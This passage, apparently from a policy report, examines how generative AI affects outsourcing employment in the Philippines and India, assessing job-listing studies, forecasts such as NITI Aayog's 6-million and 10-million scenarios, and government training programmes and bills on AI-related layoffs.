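Real wages grew more slowly in more exposed occupations, but exposure had no clear link with employment growth or the risk of unemployment. Among occupations with low complementarity, the more exposed ones also had slower employment growth and a greater rise in unemployment risk. The results also varied with an occupation's ties to the IT-BPM industry.

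This is the best support so far for using the complementarity score, since exposure alone would not have identified the jobs in difficulty. It is weaker evidence about what caused the difficulty, because the period includes the pandemic and companies had generative AI for only about two of the five years. Wages in exposed occupations might also have lagged because those jobs pay well and employers had to raise the lowest wages faster. The finding still fits accounts of Philippine call-centre workers who now handle more calls for the same base pay.

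*Automation risk and job polarization in the Philippines* (2025), a University of the Philippines student thesis, built an index of automation risk for 443 occupations and tested it on data from 2018 to 2023. Employment grew in low-paid and high-paid work and fell in middle-paid work, but automation risk had only limited and inconsistent effects. The index measured automation in general, so it is weak evidence about the effects of language models.

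The ILO found that the number of people in occupations exposed to AI across Southeast Asia rose from about 66 million in 2017 to 74 million in 2022 and 80 million in 2025, with no sign of widespread losses. But in the Philippines, the share of workers in the highest exposure category fell noticeably during 2023, and the share among people aged 15 to 24 fell sharply. Youth unemployment stayed at 6.9% between 2022 and 2023, so young people may have found other work or chosen different studies.

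AI is unlikely to explain most of that fall, because few Philippine employers could have reorganised their offices around ChatGPT within a year of its release. The ILO calls the pattern preliminary and does not attribute it to AI. The category also leaves out most call-centre workers, so it does not fill the gap in data on beginners in outsourcing.

### Job adverts in India

Job adverts respond to employers' plans faster than headcounts do. The World Bank's *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2025) used 28 million online listings from South Asia, posted between 2020 and 2025, to compare hiring before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It used the same exposure and complementarity scores as Cucio and Hennig, but with a newer version of the exposure index. In South Asia, 7% of jobs have high exposure and low complementarity, half the Philippine share, because so many people in the region farm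 or do other manual work.

The researchers compared the change in listings for exposed occupations with the change for others. A simplified version of their equation is

log(listingsₒₜ) = *α*ₒ + *δ*ₜ + *β*(exposedₒ × afterₜ) + *ε*ₒₜ

*α* and *δ* are defined as in the equation for the GPT-3 support tool, but with occupations in place of workers. "After" equals 1 once ChatGPT was available, so *β* measures the extra change in exposed occupations. Monthly listings fell by about 20% for white-collar jobs with the highest exposure and lowest complementarity, such as call-centre work and software development. Listings for exposed jobs with high complementarity did not fall. The slowdown was greatest for entry-level and middle-skilled workers and in business services.

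Job listings can fall by 20% while employment keeps growing at the same rate. A company with 100 employees that grows by 5% a year and loses 20% of its staff to resignations has to hire 25 people. If resignations drop to 15%, it can grow just as fast by hiring 20, so it advertises a fifth fewer jobs. Indian IT firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and resignations fell as the boom ended, around the time ChatGPT was released.

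The equation removes shocks that hit every occupation, but not a slump confined to technology companies. Such a slump would hit programmers and support staff, whose jobs have low complementarity, more than teachers or doctors. The steady demand for complementary jobs therefore rules out a general fall in white-collar hiring better than it rules out the end of the IT boom. The listings also come mostly from white-collar employers in Indian cities.

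Export data suggest that weak demand only partly explains the slowdown in hiring. *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (Ohnsorge, 2026), a presentation by the World Bank's chief economist for South Asia, showed that India's computer services exports surged while hiring in outsourcing occupations slowed. Companies seem to have sold more without adding staff at the old rate. However, some of those exports came from multinationals' own Indian offices, which grew faster than the large suppliers, so the firms that exported more were not necessarily the ones that slowed hiring.

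AI has also created demand for some workers. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* reports that AI-related posts rose from 2.9% of listings in January 2023 to 6.5% in March 2025. Jobs that require AI skills pay nearly 30% more than other white-collar jobs. But the rise in listings doesn't measure new positions, because an employer can add an AI skill to the advert for an existing programming job.

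Research on job adverts from before ChatGPT also found that few people benefited. Cucio and Hennig summarise a 2023 study by Copestake and colleagues, who found high pay for AI skills in Indian adverts, concentrated in particular industries, places and companies. Displacement occurred mainly at older firms that had not adopted AI. That would be consistent with mid-sized Indian suppliers having since taken work from larger ones, though the study covers an earlier generation of AI.

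### NITI Aayog's 6 million and 10 million

The most detailed forecast for India is from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. Its *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy*, published in October 2025, estimates that India had 7.5 to 8 million technology jobs in 2023. It forecasts 6 million by 2031 if India carries on as before, or 10 million if the country acts on the report's proposals. Customer service jobs, estimated at 2 to 2.5 million in 2023, would fall to 1.8 million in the first case or rise to 3.1 million in the second.

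These starting numbers are larger than Nasscom's because they include technology and customer service workers in other industries, such as a bank's own programmers. But the executive summary describes the 7.5 to 8 million as jobs in the "tech services sector", and news reports that repeat the phrase make the outsourcing industry seem bigger than it is.

NITI Aayog assumes that IT services revenue will grow by 3% to 9% a year and that the price clients pay per full-time worker will rise by 5% to 8%. It attributes the higher price to AI and a more skilled workforce. Employment then follows from

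growth in jobs = (1 + revenue growth) ÷ (1 + growth in revenue per worker) − 1

The report does not show how it combined the ranges. Pairing the slowest revenue growth with the fastest rise in price makes employment fall by 4.6% a year, and the opposite pairing makes it rise by 3.8%. Starting from 7.75 million jobs in 2025, six years at these rates gives 5.8 million and 9.7 million, close to the published scenarios. The midpoints, 6% for revenue growth and 6.5% for the rise in price, give about 7.5 million. NITI Aayog's assumptions are therefore also compatible with almost no change in employment, which neither headline number shows.

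One foreword contrasts a loss of 1.5 million jobs with "up to 4 million new opportunities", but the largest gain over 2023 in the scenarios is 3.6 million. Technology jobs would rise from 7.5 or 8 million to 10 million, a gain of 2 to 2.5 million, and customer service would add 0.6 to 1.1 million. The 4 million appears to be the difference between the two technology scenarios, 6 million and 10 million, so it would include jobs that India already has.

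Some of the report's supporting claims are inaccurate. It says technology services employ 13% of India's workforce, about ten times the true share. It also says the study of the GPT-3 support tool found no job cuts, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues lacked the data to tell. Its estimate that generative AI makes software development 10% to 20% more productive comes from a more direct source, the Boston Consulting Group's work on more than 35 pilot projects. But pilots may not represent ordinary contracts, and coding tools have improved since.

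Boston Consulting Group and Nasscom partnered on the report, and its expert council included executives from Infosys, Tech Mahindra, LTIMindtree, IBM and Teleperformance. These executives knew the industry well, but their companies could gain from public spending on training, which an alarming baseline helps justify. The optimistic scenario reassures clients and investors. Because these interests favor both pessimistic and optimistic numbers, they are a reason to check the assumptions but do not prove bias.

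The first year of data is closer to the optimistic case. Nasscom estimates that the industry's revenue grew by 6.1% and employment by 2.3% in FY26, so revenue per worker rose by about 3.7%. That is below NITI Aayog's range of 5% to 8%. At 2.3% annual growth, technology jobs would rise from 7.75 million in 2025 to 8.9 million by 2031. But one year of data will be a poor guide if AI raises output per worker much faster in the next few years.

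### Losses of 300,000 in the Philippines and 30% in India

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the Philippines could lose up to 300,000 outsourcing jobs to AI within five years. The estimate came from Avasant, a firm that advises companies on outsourcing and so stands to gain when clients want help with AI. Cucio and Hennig cite Avasant's warning without giving its assumptions, and also mention expected new work in data curation and algorithm training.

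The forecast is dramatic only if the 300,000 is a net loss. A net loss would reduce employment from 1.82 million in 2024 to 1.52 million in 2029, but the industry has so far grown, reaching 1.89 million in 2025. If the figure counts only jobs that AI removes, the industry could lose all 300,000 and still grow. The loss would average 60,000 jobs a year, which would be hard to detect in an industry where about 650,000 contact-centre workers leave their employers annually.

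The largest number for India comes from a scenario by Reuters Breakingviews, a financial commentary service, which *India's IT Giants Are Cutting Jobs for the First Time* (Ellison, 2026) reported in July. In that scenario, a workforce of 15 million in outsourcing and multinationals' offices shrinks by 30% over two years, and India's highest-spending class loses about 5 million people and $75 billion in annual spending. Ellison's article is a weak source because it appears on a site whose bylines belong to AI "minds". Breakingviews has no obvious stake in the result, although a striking scenario attracts readers.

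The base of 15 million is far larger than Nasscom's count of direct employees, and it makes the spending estimate look high. A 30% cut would remove 4.5 million jobs, and $75 billion spread across them is nearly $17,000 each, more than four times a new engineer's salary. Other forecasts start from different totals. Analysts at the broker Bernstein, in a passage reposted on Slashdot, described a potential "doomsday scenario" for a services export sector with over 10 million workers.

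The speed is even harder to believe. At the recent resignation rate of about 13% a year, a complete hiring freeze would shrink the workforce by only 24% in two years, so employers would also have to dismiss people to reach a 30% cut. The five largest Indian suppliers grew by 0.4% in the year to September 2026. The scenario is useful for estimating how much consumer spending depends on these jobs, but it is not evidence that the cut will happen.

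Revenue forecasts are less dramatic. According to Ellison, the Indian broker Motilal Oswal expects AI to eliminate 9% to 12% of the industry's revenue over four years, or roughly 2% to 3% a year, which new contracts could replace. Brokers earn money when investors trade on their research, so they gain from strong views in either direction.

### Which forecasts can already be judged

The table converts each scenario into a yearly rate, using the midpoint of the starting range where there is one, and compares it with the latest growth. The Indian rates run from 2023 because the published starting numbers are from that year.

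| Scenario | End date | Implied change per year | Latest growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian technology jobs fall to 6 million | 2031 | −3% | +2.3% (FY26) |
| Indian technology jobs rise to 10 million | 2031 | +3% | +2.3% (FY26) |
| Indian customer service jobs fall to 1.8 million | 2031 | −3% | about +1% (2024–25) |
| Indian customer service jobs rise to 3.1 million | 2031 | +4% | about +1% (2024–25) |
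| Philippine outsourcing loses 300,000 jobs net | 2029 | −4% | +4% (2025) |
| Indian outsourcing loses 30% of its jobs | 2028 | −16% | +2.3% (FY26) |

None of these forecasts has reached its target date, so the comparison can only show whether employment is on the predicted path. The growth figures for customer service also cover a narrower group than NITI Aayog's forecast does. If customer service employment grew 1% a year, it would end up between the two scenarios.

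Ellison projected that India's technology industry would lose 25,000 to 35,000 jobs in 2026. By December, Business Today had counted more than 18,000 jobs cut or at risk. By that count the projection was too high, although lists of announced layoffs miss people whom companies dismiss quietly.

Cucio and Hennig cite a 2017 ILO study that put 89% of Philippine BPO workers at high risk of automation. The study covered cloud computing and robotic process automation (software that carries out fixed sequences of routine steps). Employment in the industry has nearly doubled since 2016, according to the figures Torsten Slok used. Software took over some routine tasks, but clients sent more than enough other work to replace them. The estimate gave no timeframe, so it was not strictly a forecast, but anyone who read it as a forecast for the following decade would have been badly wrong.

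The Philippine industry's abandoned target of 2.5 million jobs by 2028 was too optimistic. Pessimists and optimists have both made large mistakes, and they tended to assume that recent trends in technology or hiring would continue without much resistance.

### Scores built on older AI

The exposure scores in the IMF paper probably understate what AI can now do, because they are based on ten applications that predate ChatGPT. These include recognising musical recordings and playing video games, but not an AI agent that looks up an account, decides whether a customer qualifies for a refund and issues it. The World Bank's version is from 2023 and concentrates on text and image generation. The ILO's index, from May 2025, is the most recent of the three.

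Updating the IMF scores might not raise the 14% figure. Cucio and Hennig call an occupation highly exposed when its score is above the median, so half of all occupations always qualify. If AI became twice as good at everything, the ranking of occupations and the share of exposed workers would stay the same. The figure can change only if some occupations overtake others in the ranking or people change jobs, so it cannot be used to track AI's progress over time.

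The complementarity scores may also be out of date. They treat communication as one of the features that protect a job, but in the Philippine recruitment experiment an AI agent interviewed applicants by phone and did better than human recruiters on the main outcomes. Human recruiters still made the hiring decisions, so responsibility protected them more than conversation did. Call-centre workers mostly talk to strangers by phone and apply rules set by the client, so they may get little protection from either.

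Early predictions of AI use were also low. Cucio and Hennig cite a forecast, from a 2023 study for the consultancy Access Partnership, that only 1% of Filipino workers would use generative AI for more than a fifth of their work. A call-centre worker whose AI assistance tool analyses every conversation has arguably passed that level already, although nobody has published a count of such workers.

But companies don't immediately adopt AI when it becomes more capable. The ILO examined conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in six Southeast Asian countries in February 2026. Programming and mathematical work made up the largest share, and office and administrative support a relatively small one, despite its high exposure. These data come from one product and exclude AI that companies have built into their own call-centre systems, so they probably miss much of the outsourcing industry's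 use of AI.

Testing current AI systems on requests that Philippine and Indian workers receive would give the industry a better guide. Researchers could repeat the test each year, measure the share of requests that AI resolves without the customer coming back, and compare that share with hiring at the companies involved. Unlike a ranking of occupations, the share would rise as the technology improved.

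## The Philippine government's response

The Philippine government has responded to AI in outsourcing mainly by promising training courses for hundreds of thousands of people. It has also adopted a national AI strategy and created an AI council. Bills that would restrict AI-related layoffs or give call-centre workers more rights are still in Congress.

### Promises of training

In April 2025 President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. endorsed training budgets for up to 340,000 people, including college students and "near-hires" (applicants who fall just short of qualifying for a job). The Private Sector Advisory Council, a group of business leaders who advise the president, announced the decision. IBPAP later said that the government had committed 740 million pesos (about $13 million), starting in the second half of 2025, according to Malaya Business Insight's *IT-BPM to kickstart govt-approved P740M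 upskill plan in H2* (2025).

IBPAP described training 340,000 people as a three-year goal, but Flores (2025), in *Marcos OKs funding for upskilling BPO workers*, gave it as an annual one. The budget looks small in either case. Spread over 340,000 people, 740 million pesos is about 2,200 pesos ($38) each, less than two days' pay for the average IT-BPM employee. If the money covers only the first of three years, it comes to about 6,500 pesos each.

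For comparison, the budget department (DBM) announced 3.4 billion pesos for free vocational courses for about 38,000 students, or roughly 89,000 pesos each. At that rate, the 740 million pesos for outsourcing would train about 8,300 people, so the courses must be much shorter or more funding will be needed. IBPAP said only that it would contribute to the goal.

Neither the government nor IBPAP appears to have published how much of the money they have spent, how many people have finished a course, or how many got a job as a result. In August 2026, People Matters' *Generative AI puts Philippines BPO jobs under pressure* still described the training of more than 300,000 workers as a commitment. It quoted Leandro Aguirre of the information technology department saying the country was "a bit behind".

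The aim of upskilling one million outsourcing workers by 2028 is even harder to confirm. Nearshore Americas attributes it to the Marcos administration but names no official document. The number may come from the annual version of the other promise, since 340,000 people a year for three years makes 1.02 million. It may also come from confusion with a jobs target, since Gita-Carlos (2023), of the state news agency, reported a plan by PSAC and IBPAP to add one million IT-BPM jobs by 2028. One million workers would be more than half of the sector's workforce.

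A third figure, $25 million a year for reskilling, is not government money. *Philippines Commits $25M Annually to Shield BPO Workforce From AI Disruption*, a blog post by Robles for the outsourcing company Unity Connect, credits the country in its headline but says IBPAP's member firms will set up the training. The sum equals about $13 a year for each worker in the sector, or six cents per $100 of revenue. It probably excludes ordinary induction courses, because contact centres hire some 700,000 people a year and $25 million would be only about $35 per hire.

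Other training plans have moved slowly. In June 2025 PSAC backed a national AI upskilling roadmap and recommended that the education and training agencies carry it out (Manila Bulletin, 2025, *Govt private sector launch nationwide AI training*). That August the government was preparing an AI Academy with practical, industry-specific courses (Crescini, 2025, *Inside Philippine gov't's plan to upskill workers in AI*). A year later Marcos was calling for more AI training (Geducos, 2026, *PBBM pushes AI, digital upskilling for ‘jobs of the future’*). PSAC, meanwhile, wanted a task force to carry out the national AI strategy (Esguerra, *PSAC proposes AI task force as PBBM pushes future-ready workforce*).

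The outsourcing commitment equals less than 4% of the 2025 budget of TESDA, the state training agency, which was 20.73 billion pesos. Yet in January 2025 the agency's planned office for training inside companies had no funding, according to the presidential broadcaster, RTVM (2025). Congress had passed a law to expand that kind of training two months earlier.

### Laws, strategies and tax incentives

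The Trabaho Para sa Bayan ("jobs for the nation") Act of 2023 requires the government to have a ten-year employment plan. Marcos said the plan would help create at least three million jobs by 2028, RTVM reported. The Act coordinates government agencies, but it gives workers who lose their jobs to AI no right to retraining or replacement income. When the government launched the plan in May 2025, planning official Rosemarie Edillon argued for faster adoption of AI because it would make workers more productive (Crismundo, 2025).

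The trade department published a National AI Strategy Roadmap in 2021. In 2024, it updated the roadmap and opened a centre for AI research. President Marcos approved a wider National AI Strategy in 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Bill of rights law needed as Philippines moves deeper into AI sphere* (2026). These documents set priorities for government agencies but place no duties on private employers.

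On November 12, 2026, Marcos signed Executive Order 131, creating a National Artificial Intelligence Council that reports directly to the president. Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy* (2026) says the Executive Secretary will chair it, with the planning secretary as vice chair. The order also adopted a framework covering ethics, standards, risk-based policy and resources. The council could fix some of the coordination problems that PSAC complained about, but it is less than a month old. Congress would still have to pass any new conditions for dismissing workers.

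The largest sums in the government's AI plans are for infrastructure, and they are mostly investments it hopes to attract. A masterplan announced in June aims for up to 1.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2033, up to $12 billion in investment and 500,000 jobs, according to Newsbytes.PH's *PH masterplan for AI targets up to $12B in investments, 500K jobs* (2026). By September, the government had a $34.4 billion plan that relied on private capital, according to Zapanta's *PH sets $34-B plan to catch up in AI race* (2026). Data centres need few permanent staff, so most of the 500,000 jobs would have to be in companies that use the computing power.

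The Philippines already gives outsourcing firms tax incentives. Under the CREATE Act of 2021 and its 2024 amendment, a registered exporter pays no income tax for four to seven years. It can then pay either 5% of gross income in place of most other taxes, or 20% of profits with extra deductions. The 2024 law also lets IT-BPM firms in economic zones keep their incentives while up to half of their employees work from home.

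One of the extra deductions lets a firm count its training costs twice. At a 20% tax rate, the second deduction saves it 200,000 pesos in tax for every million pesos it spends on training. But a firm that chooses the 5% tax gets no such benefit. Congress could encourage more training by extending the incentive to those firms, or by requiring them to train staff in return for the 5% rate.

### Bills on AI and layoffs

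By June 2026, members of the current Congress had filed about 40 House bills and seven Senate bills on AI, according to Rappler's *How AI governance is taking shape in the Philippines* (2026). One of these bills, described in Policy Observatory's *HB 00013* (2025), would set up an AI council and address job displacement. A separate Career Transition Assistance bill would help workers retrain and move to other industries. Diskurso PH (2026) quotes one of the bill's advocates, a lawmaker named Poe, as saying that "AI adoption without worker transition is not progress".

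| Bill | Main proposal | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| House Bill 13 | AI council and measures on job displacement | Pending since July 2025 |
| Senate Bill 2563 | Notice, reskilling and higher separation pay in AI layoffs | Filed; reported November 2026 |
| Senate Bill 1493 | Minimum pay, job security and disaster safeguards for BPO workers | Committee hearing, January 2026 |
| BPO Workers Protection Act | Merges five House bills on similar subjects | Draft, April 2026 |
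| National AI Development Plan Bill | National plan for AI | "Upcoming priority", August 2026 |

As of August 6, 2026, none of these bills was among the 57 that the president and congressional leaders had agreed to prioritise, according to LEDAC (2026), the council where they negotiate a common agenda. LEDAC listed the AI development plan separately as an upcoming priority and did not mention either bill for BPO workers.

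Senate Bill 2563, by Senator Erwin Tulfo, deals most directly with AI layoffs. The Labor Code already lets employers dismiss workers because of redundancy or labour-saving equipment, with one month's notice and usually at least a month's pay for each year of service. Newsbytes.PH's *Tulfo seeks six-month notice, reskilling before AI-related layoffs* (2026) reports that the bill would extend the notice to six months, raise the separation pay and require employers to try reskilling first. Employers would also have to show that they had no alternative to adopting AI and dismissing the workers. But the bill accepts cost savings as a valid reason, so its effect would depend on how strictly labour tribunals applied the other conditions.

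The bill would not cover many of the ways outsourcing jobs disappear. If an American client installs an AI agent and cancels its contract, its supplier in Manila can dismiss people for lack of work without having adopted any AI itself. A contact centre with 40% annual staff turnover can shrink without laying anyone off. Employers could also avoid the stricter rules by not mentioning AI, as Jose's former employer did when it recorded its cuts as redundancies.

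Paul Quintos of the University of the Philippines told People Matters that some companies blame AI for layoffs actually caused by weak demand, a practice he called "AI washing". The bill would make it more expensive for companies to blame AI. A law that applied to any large layoff, whatever its stated cause, would be harder to avoid.

### Bills for call-centre workers

Mylene Cabalona, president of the BPO Industry Employees Network (BIEN), told BusinessWorld that call-centre workers have been seeking a law specifically for them since 2013. In July 2020 a House committee was merging five bills, according to Manila Bulletin's *House panel steps up to provide protection to BPO workers* (2020). The House merged another five in April 2026.

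The campaign gained attention after an earthquake hit Cebu in September 2025 and workers said managers had refused to let them leave their desks. Senator Raffy Tulfo, Erwin's brother, filed Senate Bill 1493 that November. It would set a minimum wage for the industry, give employees regular status after training or probation, and improve medical benefits and disaster safety. At a hearing on January 21, workers told senators about unsafe conditions and inadequate healthcare, People Matters reported.

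The House draft is weaker than some of the bills it replaced. SALIGAN (2026), a Philippine legal aid group, supports the draft's six-month limit on floating status (the unpaid suspensions described earlier), but this limit largely repeats existing law. The draft guarantees the right to organise but drops a ban on "red-tagging", or labelling union members as communists or terrorists. It encourages hazard pay but doesn't require it. It would require electronic monitoring to be work-related, proportionate and not unduly intrusive, which could limit AI tools that score every call. SALIGAN mentions no provision that would give workers a say in whether a company adopts such tools.

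The draft also replaces an entry-level salary of 36,000 pesos a month with the ordinary minimum wage. Entry-level workers now earn 20,000 to 35,000 pesos, so the higher floor would have given many of them a large raise, but it would also have made AI more attractive to clients. Raising a 20,000-peso salary to 36,000 adds about $280 a month, or roughly 18 cents per contact at ten contacts an hour, compared with an estimated $1.00 to $1.50 for an offshore contact in India. The increase alone would rarely lead a client to automate, though it could matter for simple requests that AI can already handle at about the same price.

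### What workers want, and the replies

BIEN wants the government to regulate AI at work and require companies to tell employees how it will affect their jobs. It also thinks companies should not use AI mainly to cut costs. In Davao Today's *AI agents to wipe out call center industry*, Cabalona said workers generally welcome tools that make their work easier. But she said hundreds of people were reassigned, put on floating status or lost their jobs after companies introduced automatic call scoring.

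Cabalona considers unions the only way to protect these workers. She told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that the industry has no unions and that the government "seems to want to keep it that way" to attract investors. A union could negotiate over retraining, performance targets and the use of recordings before a company installed a system, which an individual worker on probation has little chance of doing. "Lisa", a content writer who edited AI-generated text, lost her job a month before she was due to become permanent.

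Emmanuel David, co-convener of another group, the Alliance of Call Center Workers, said companies had stopped training people altogether, according to Nearshore Americas. But IBPAP says many firms are teaching employees programming, data analysis and AI ethics, and Teleperformance, Accenture and Concentrix say they are retraining staff. Both accounts could be true of different companies, and none of these statements includes how many call-centre workers were trained or how long the training lasted. Clouie, a trainer in Davao, told Davao Today that she was teaching herself spreadsheet formulas and wanted face-to-face courses as well as digital modules.

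Jack Madrid, then IBPAP's president, said that many employees whose work had been automated had moved to other roles. IBPAP said it was reviewing Senate Bill 1493 and consulting its members. Labor Secretary Bienvenido Laguesma promised a technical review of the bill and hoped for a law that would benefit both sides. Aguirre, of the information technology department, said that employers should not be the only ones to benefit from AI. None of these replies commits the government or the industry to giving workers a role in decisions about AI.

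### The move to higher-value services

The government and IBPAP want the industry to rely less on simple calls. Planning secretary Arsenio Balisacan has called for higher-value services, better infrastructure and workers prepared for AI (Lopez, 2026, *Balisacan*). In The Straits Times, JC Punongbayan names complex customer support, financial analysis, healthcare administration and supervision of automated processes as possibilities.

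IBPAP's own targets imply only a modest change in the work. In its best case for 2028, revenue per worker rises from $21,300 to $23,600, or about 3.4% a year, which is not much more than inflation. IT services can stand in for higher-value work, since they earn $33,300 per worker against $20,100 in contact centres and business processes. If prices stayed the same, the share of workers who would have to move from one group to the other is

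2,300 ÷ (33,300 − 20,100) ≈ 17%

That is about 370,000 people. If prices rose by 2.5% a year in both groups, the same calculation would give about 4.5%, or 95,000 people. The target could therefore be met with most people in the industry still doing roughly what they do now.

Few sources count the new jobs. Emmanuel Lallana of the University of the Philippines told Davao Today about a forecast of roughly 100,000 new positions over five years, alongside a net loss of 300,000. By comparison, the technology company Amihan Global Strategies is spending $1 million, or about $500 a person, to train up to 2,000 AI engineers, according to *$1-M AI push targets higher-value outsourcing jobs* (Romero-Alcazar, 2026). Those 2,000 engineers would equal about 0.1% of the sector's workforce.

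Multinationals' own offices (GCCs) are another hope. A circulating estimate with no clear author or method is that they could absorb 10% to 30% of outsourcing workers, or 189,000 to 567,000 people. The top of that range is more than twice the 250,000 jobs that IBPAP expects the entire sector to add by 2028 in its best case. Even India's much larger GCC industry, at its forecast growth of 100,000 to 150,000 jobs a year, would need about four to six years to add 567,000. The lower end is more plausible, but a bank that needs accountants for its GCC has little reason to hire people whose experience is in handling customers' phone bills.

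Some current workers could move up without much retraining. Experienced call-centre workers already handle difficult complaints, and quality analysts can find mistakes in a conversation. But financial analysis and clinical work require qualifications that a short course cannot provide. Cabalona points out that the industry trained most of its people in speaking and empathy, which leaves a wide skills gap between them and technical staff.

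Supervising AI may also be a temporary job. Ivan Peregrina and his colleagues checked an AI tool's scores until their employer no longer needed them. Kaveh Vahdat, a consultant who has worked with Philippine firms, recommends prompt engineering (writing instructions for AI), but newer models need less careful instructions than older ones.

The country's schools and labour market add to the difficulty. An industry index ranked the Philippines fifth of 25 outsourcing destinations for AI readiness, with high AI literacy among workers but weaknesses in education and talent development, according to Newsbytes.PH's *PH ranks 5th in outsourcing AI readiness, trails Malaysia in SE Asia* (2026). Skilled Filipinos can also earn more overseas, a problem economists raised in Newsbytes.PH's *PH urged to rethink workforce strategy as AI threatens clerical jobs* (2026). Successful training in nursing or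 engineering may therefore help the trainee more than the local industry.

### "Upskill into what?"

Punongbayan argues that training policy should begin with the question "upskill into what?" He wants agencies and IBPAP to identify the tasks employers need done, the skills workers lack and the jobs trainees could realistically get. He would judge publicly supported programmes by placement, retention and earnings. He also wants employers to offer paid apprenticeships, because AI is taking over the simple tasks on which beginners used to learn. In People Matters' *Will AI take Filipino jobs?*, Khalid Hassan, the ILO's director for the Philippines, also called for apprenticeships and employment services. He said that training often fails to keep up with investment because agencies and employers plan separately.

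These measures would be better than counting certificates, but they need a comparison group. Philippine contact centres hire so many people that even a useless course could have a high placement rate. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 suitable people apply for 500 places and a lottery decides who gets them. A year later, 70% of the trainees and 64% of those not selected have jobs. The programme could truthfully report 350 people in work, but only about 30 of them would have jobs because of the training. Retention should count time in any suitable job, since changing employers is normal in this industry and often brings a raise.

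Evaluations elsewhere give little reason to expect much from large, cheap programmes. *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?* (David McKenzie, 2017), a review of the evidence, found that vocational training raised employment by about two percentage points on average, at a cost of $17,000 to $60,000 for each additional person in work. At that cost, the Philippine government's $13 million would put only about 200 to 800 more people in jobs. Most of the programmes served unemployed people, often young ones, so the results may differ for call-centre workers who need to keep the jobs they have.

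Training has worked better when it prepares people for specific jobs. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), Katz, Roth and colleagues examined randomised trials of American programmes that trained low-wage workers for industries with strong demand, and found lasting earnings gains of more than 10%. But the programmes screened applicants and supported them while they trained and looked for work, which is hard to do for 340,000 people at $38 each.

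The closest American precedent for retraining displaced workers is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which served people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) compared similar applicants whose cases happened to go to stricter or more lenient officials. Those who received the assistance earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although the annual gain had faded by the end. They could draw income support while they studied, whereas a Filipino worker on floating status receives no pay.

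Some Philippine evidence also favours learning on the job. Beam and Quimbo, in *The Impact of Short-Term Employment for Low-Income Youth*, studied a government programme that randomly offered temporary work to students from poor families. Eight to 12 months later, employment was 4.4 percentage points higher among those who received the offer. These students differ from displaced call-centre workers, but the result supports Punongbayan's case for paid apprenticeships. TESDA could test apprenticeships in outsourcing by allocating places by lottery when too many people apply, then using social security records to follow applicants who did and did not get a place.

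## The Indian government's response

In its main AI programme, the Indian government has budgeted five times as much for computing power as for skills. Ministers say that AI will create new kinds of work and that training will prepare people for it. They have not announced a separate scheme for people who lose outsourcing jobs to AI.

### What ministers say about AI and jobs

In July 2023 a member of parliament asked whether the government had evaluated generative AI's effect on job losses. The IT ministry said it had not, and added that AI "is not leading to any job losses", according to Daily Excelsior's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) not leading to job losses, says IT Ministry*. In July 2025, labour minister Mansukh Mandaviya also said there was "absolutely no threat to workforce or jobs" (ANI, 2025). TCS announced its plan to lay off 12,000 people less than a week later.

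Prime Minister Narendra Modi has been more careful. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he called job loss AI's "most feared disruption" but said history showed that "work does not disappear due to technology", according to PMIndia's official text. A year later he told the news agency ANI that AI was both an opportunity and a challenge for the IT sector, and that it "isn't replacing the IT sector. It is transforming it." He also acknowledged young people's fears and offered training as the answer, according to PMIndia's transcript, *India should be among the top three AI superpowers globally*. Semafor reported in August 2026 that Modi had played down concerns about displacement. In November he told a skills ceremony in Lucknow that "no one can take away the livelihood of a skilled person", according to IANS's *'Skills, not AI, will secure livelihoods'* (2026).

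Modi also told ANI that the IT sector could reach $400 billion by 2030. Getting there from $315 billion in FY26 would require growth of about 6% a year, roughly the current rate. But if revenue per worker also rose by 6% a year, which is within NITI Aayog's range, the industry could reach $400 billion without adding workers.

The government has little evidence of its own on job losses. When an MP asked how many people had become unemployed because of AI in the previous three years, the Ministry of Labour and Employment began its reply, *Impact of AI on Employment* (2025), by citing a Nasscom report. In December 2025, another MP asked whether the government had studied potential job losses or planned to. The ministry's answer, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2025), names no study. It says that India's AI talent will grow from 600,000–650,000 professionals to more than 1.25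 million by 2027, at 15% a year.

That forecast seems to count vacancies as workers. The Star reports nearly the same figures, but as a projection of demand for AI talent. NITI Aayog uses annual growth rates of 15% for supply and 25% for demand, and at 15% the number of professionals would take about five years to double. The ministry's reply therefore probably describes a shortage of specialists, and it does not address how many support staff or testers will lose work.

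### NITI Aayog's roadmap

In its October 2025 roadmap, NITI Aayog warned of "irreversible job losses" if India carried on as before. The think tank's main proposal is an India AI Talent Mission, a single body to coordinate training schemes now scattered across ministries.

The first is education. NITI Aayog wants AI taught in schools and undergraduate courses, AI departments in universities, staff exchanges between universities and companies, and many more doctoral fellowships. India produces fewer than 500 AI-related PhDs a year, and an existing government fellowship supports only 100 students annually.

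The mission would also recruit researchers from abroad, where about 44% of India's top AI researchers work. To attract them, NITI Aayog proposes better grants and salaries, a special visa, and priority access to government-funded computing. For people already in the industry, it proposes part-time master's and doctoral programmes, and AI literacy courses through existing apprenticeship and short-course schemes. The proposed mission would also work with the IndiaAI Mission, the government's existing AI programme, on a public library of datasets and models and a national computing grid.

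The training proposals do not fit the roadmap's account of who is at risk. The roadmap's two imaginary examples are Aman, who answers first-level technical support requests in Chennai, and Rekha, a junior software tester in Pune. It says that AI can already replace someone in Aman's job "seamlessly", and suggests that he could move up to second- or third-level support. A doctorate will not help him do that, and it is unclear how many higher-level jobs there would be, because the roadmap also predicts smaller teams with fewer layers.

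NITI Aayog expects some extra work to come from abroad even without a new policy. Software that translates speech or changes a caller's accent could let Indian call centres take calls that companies now keep in their own countries or send to nearby ones. NITI Aayog says large customer-service firms already report more Indian jobs for this reason, but it gives no numbers. The same software would make it easier to move the calls to a country with lower wages than India's.

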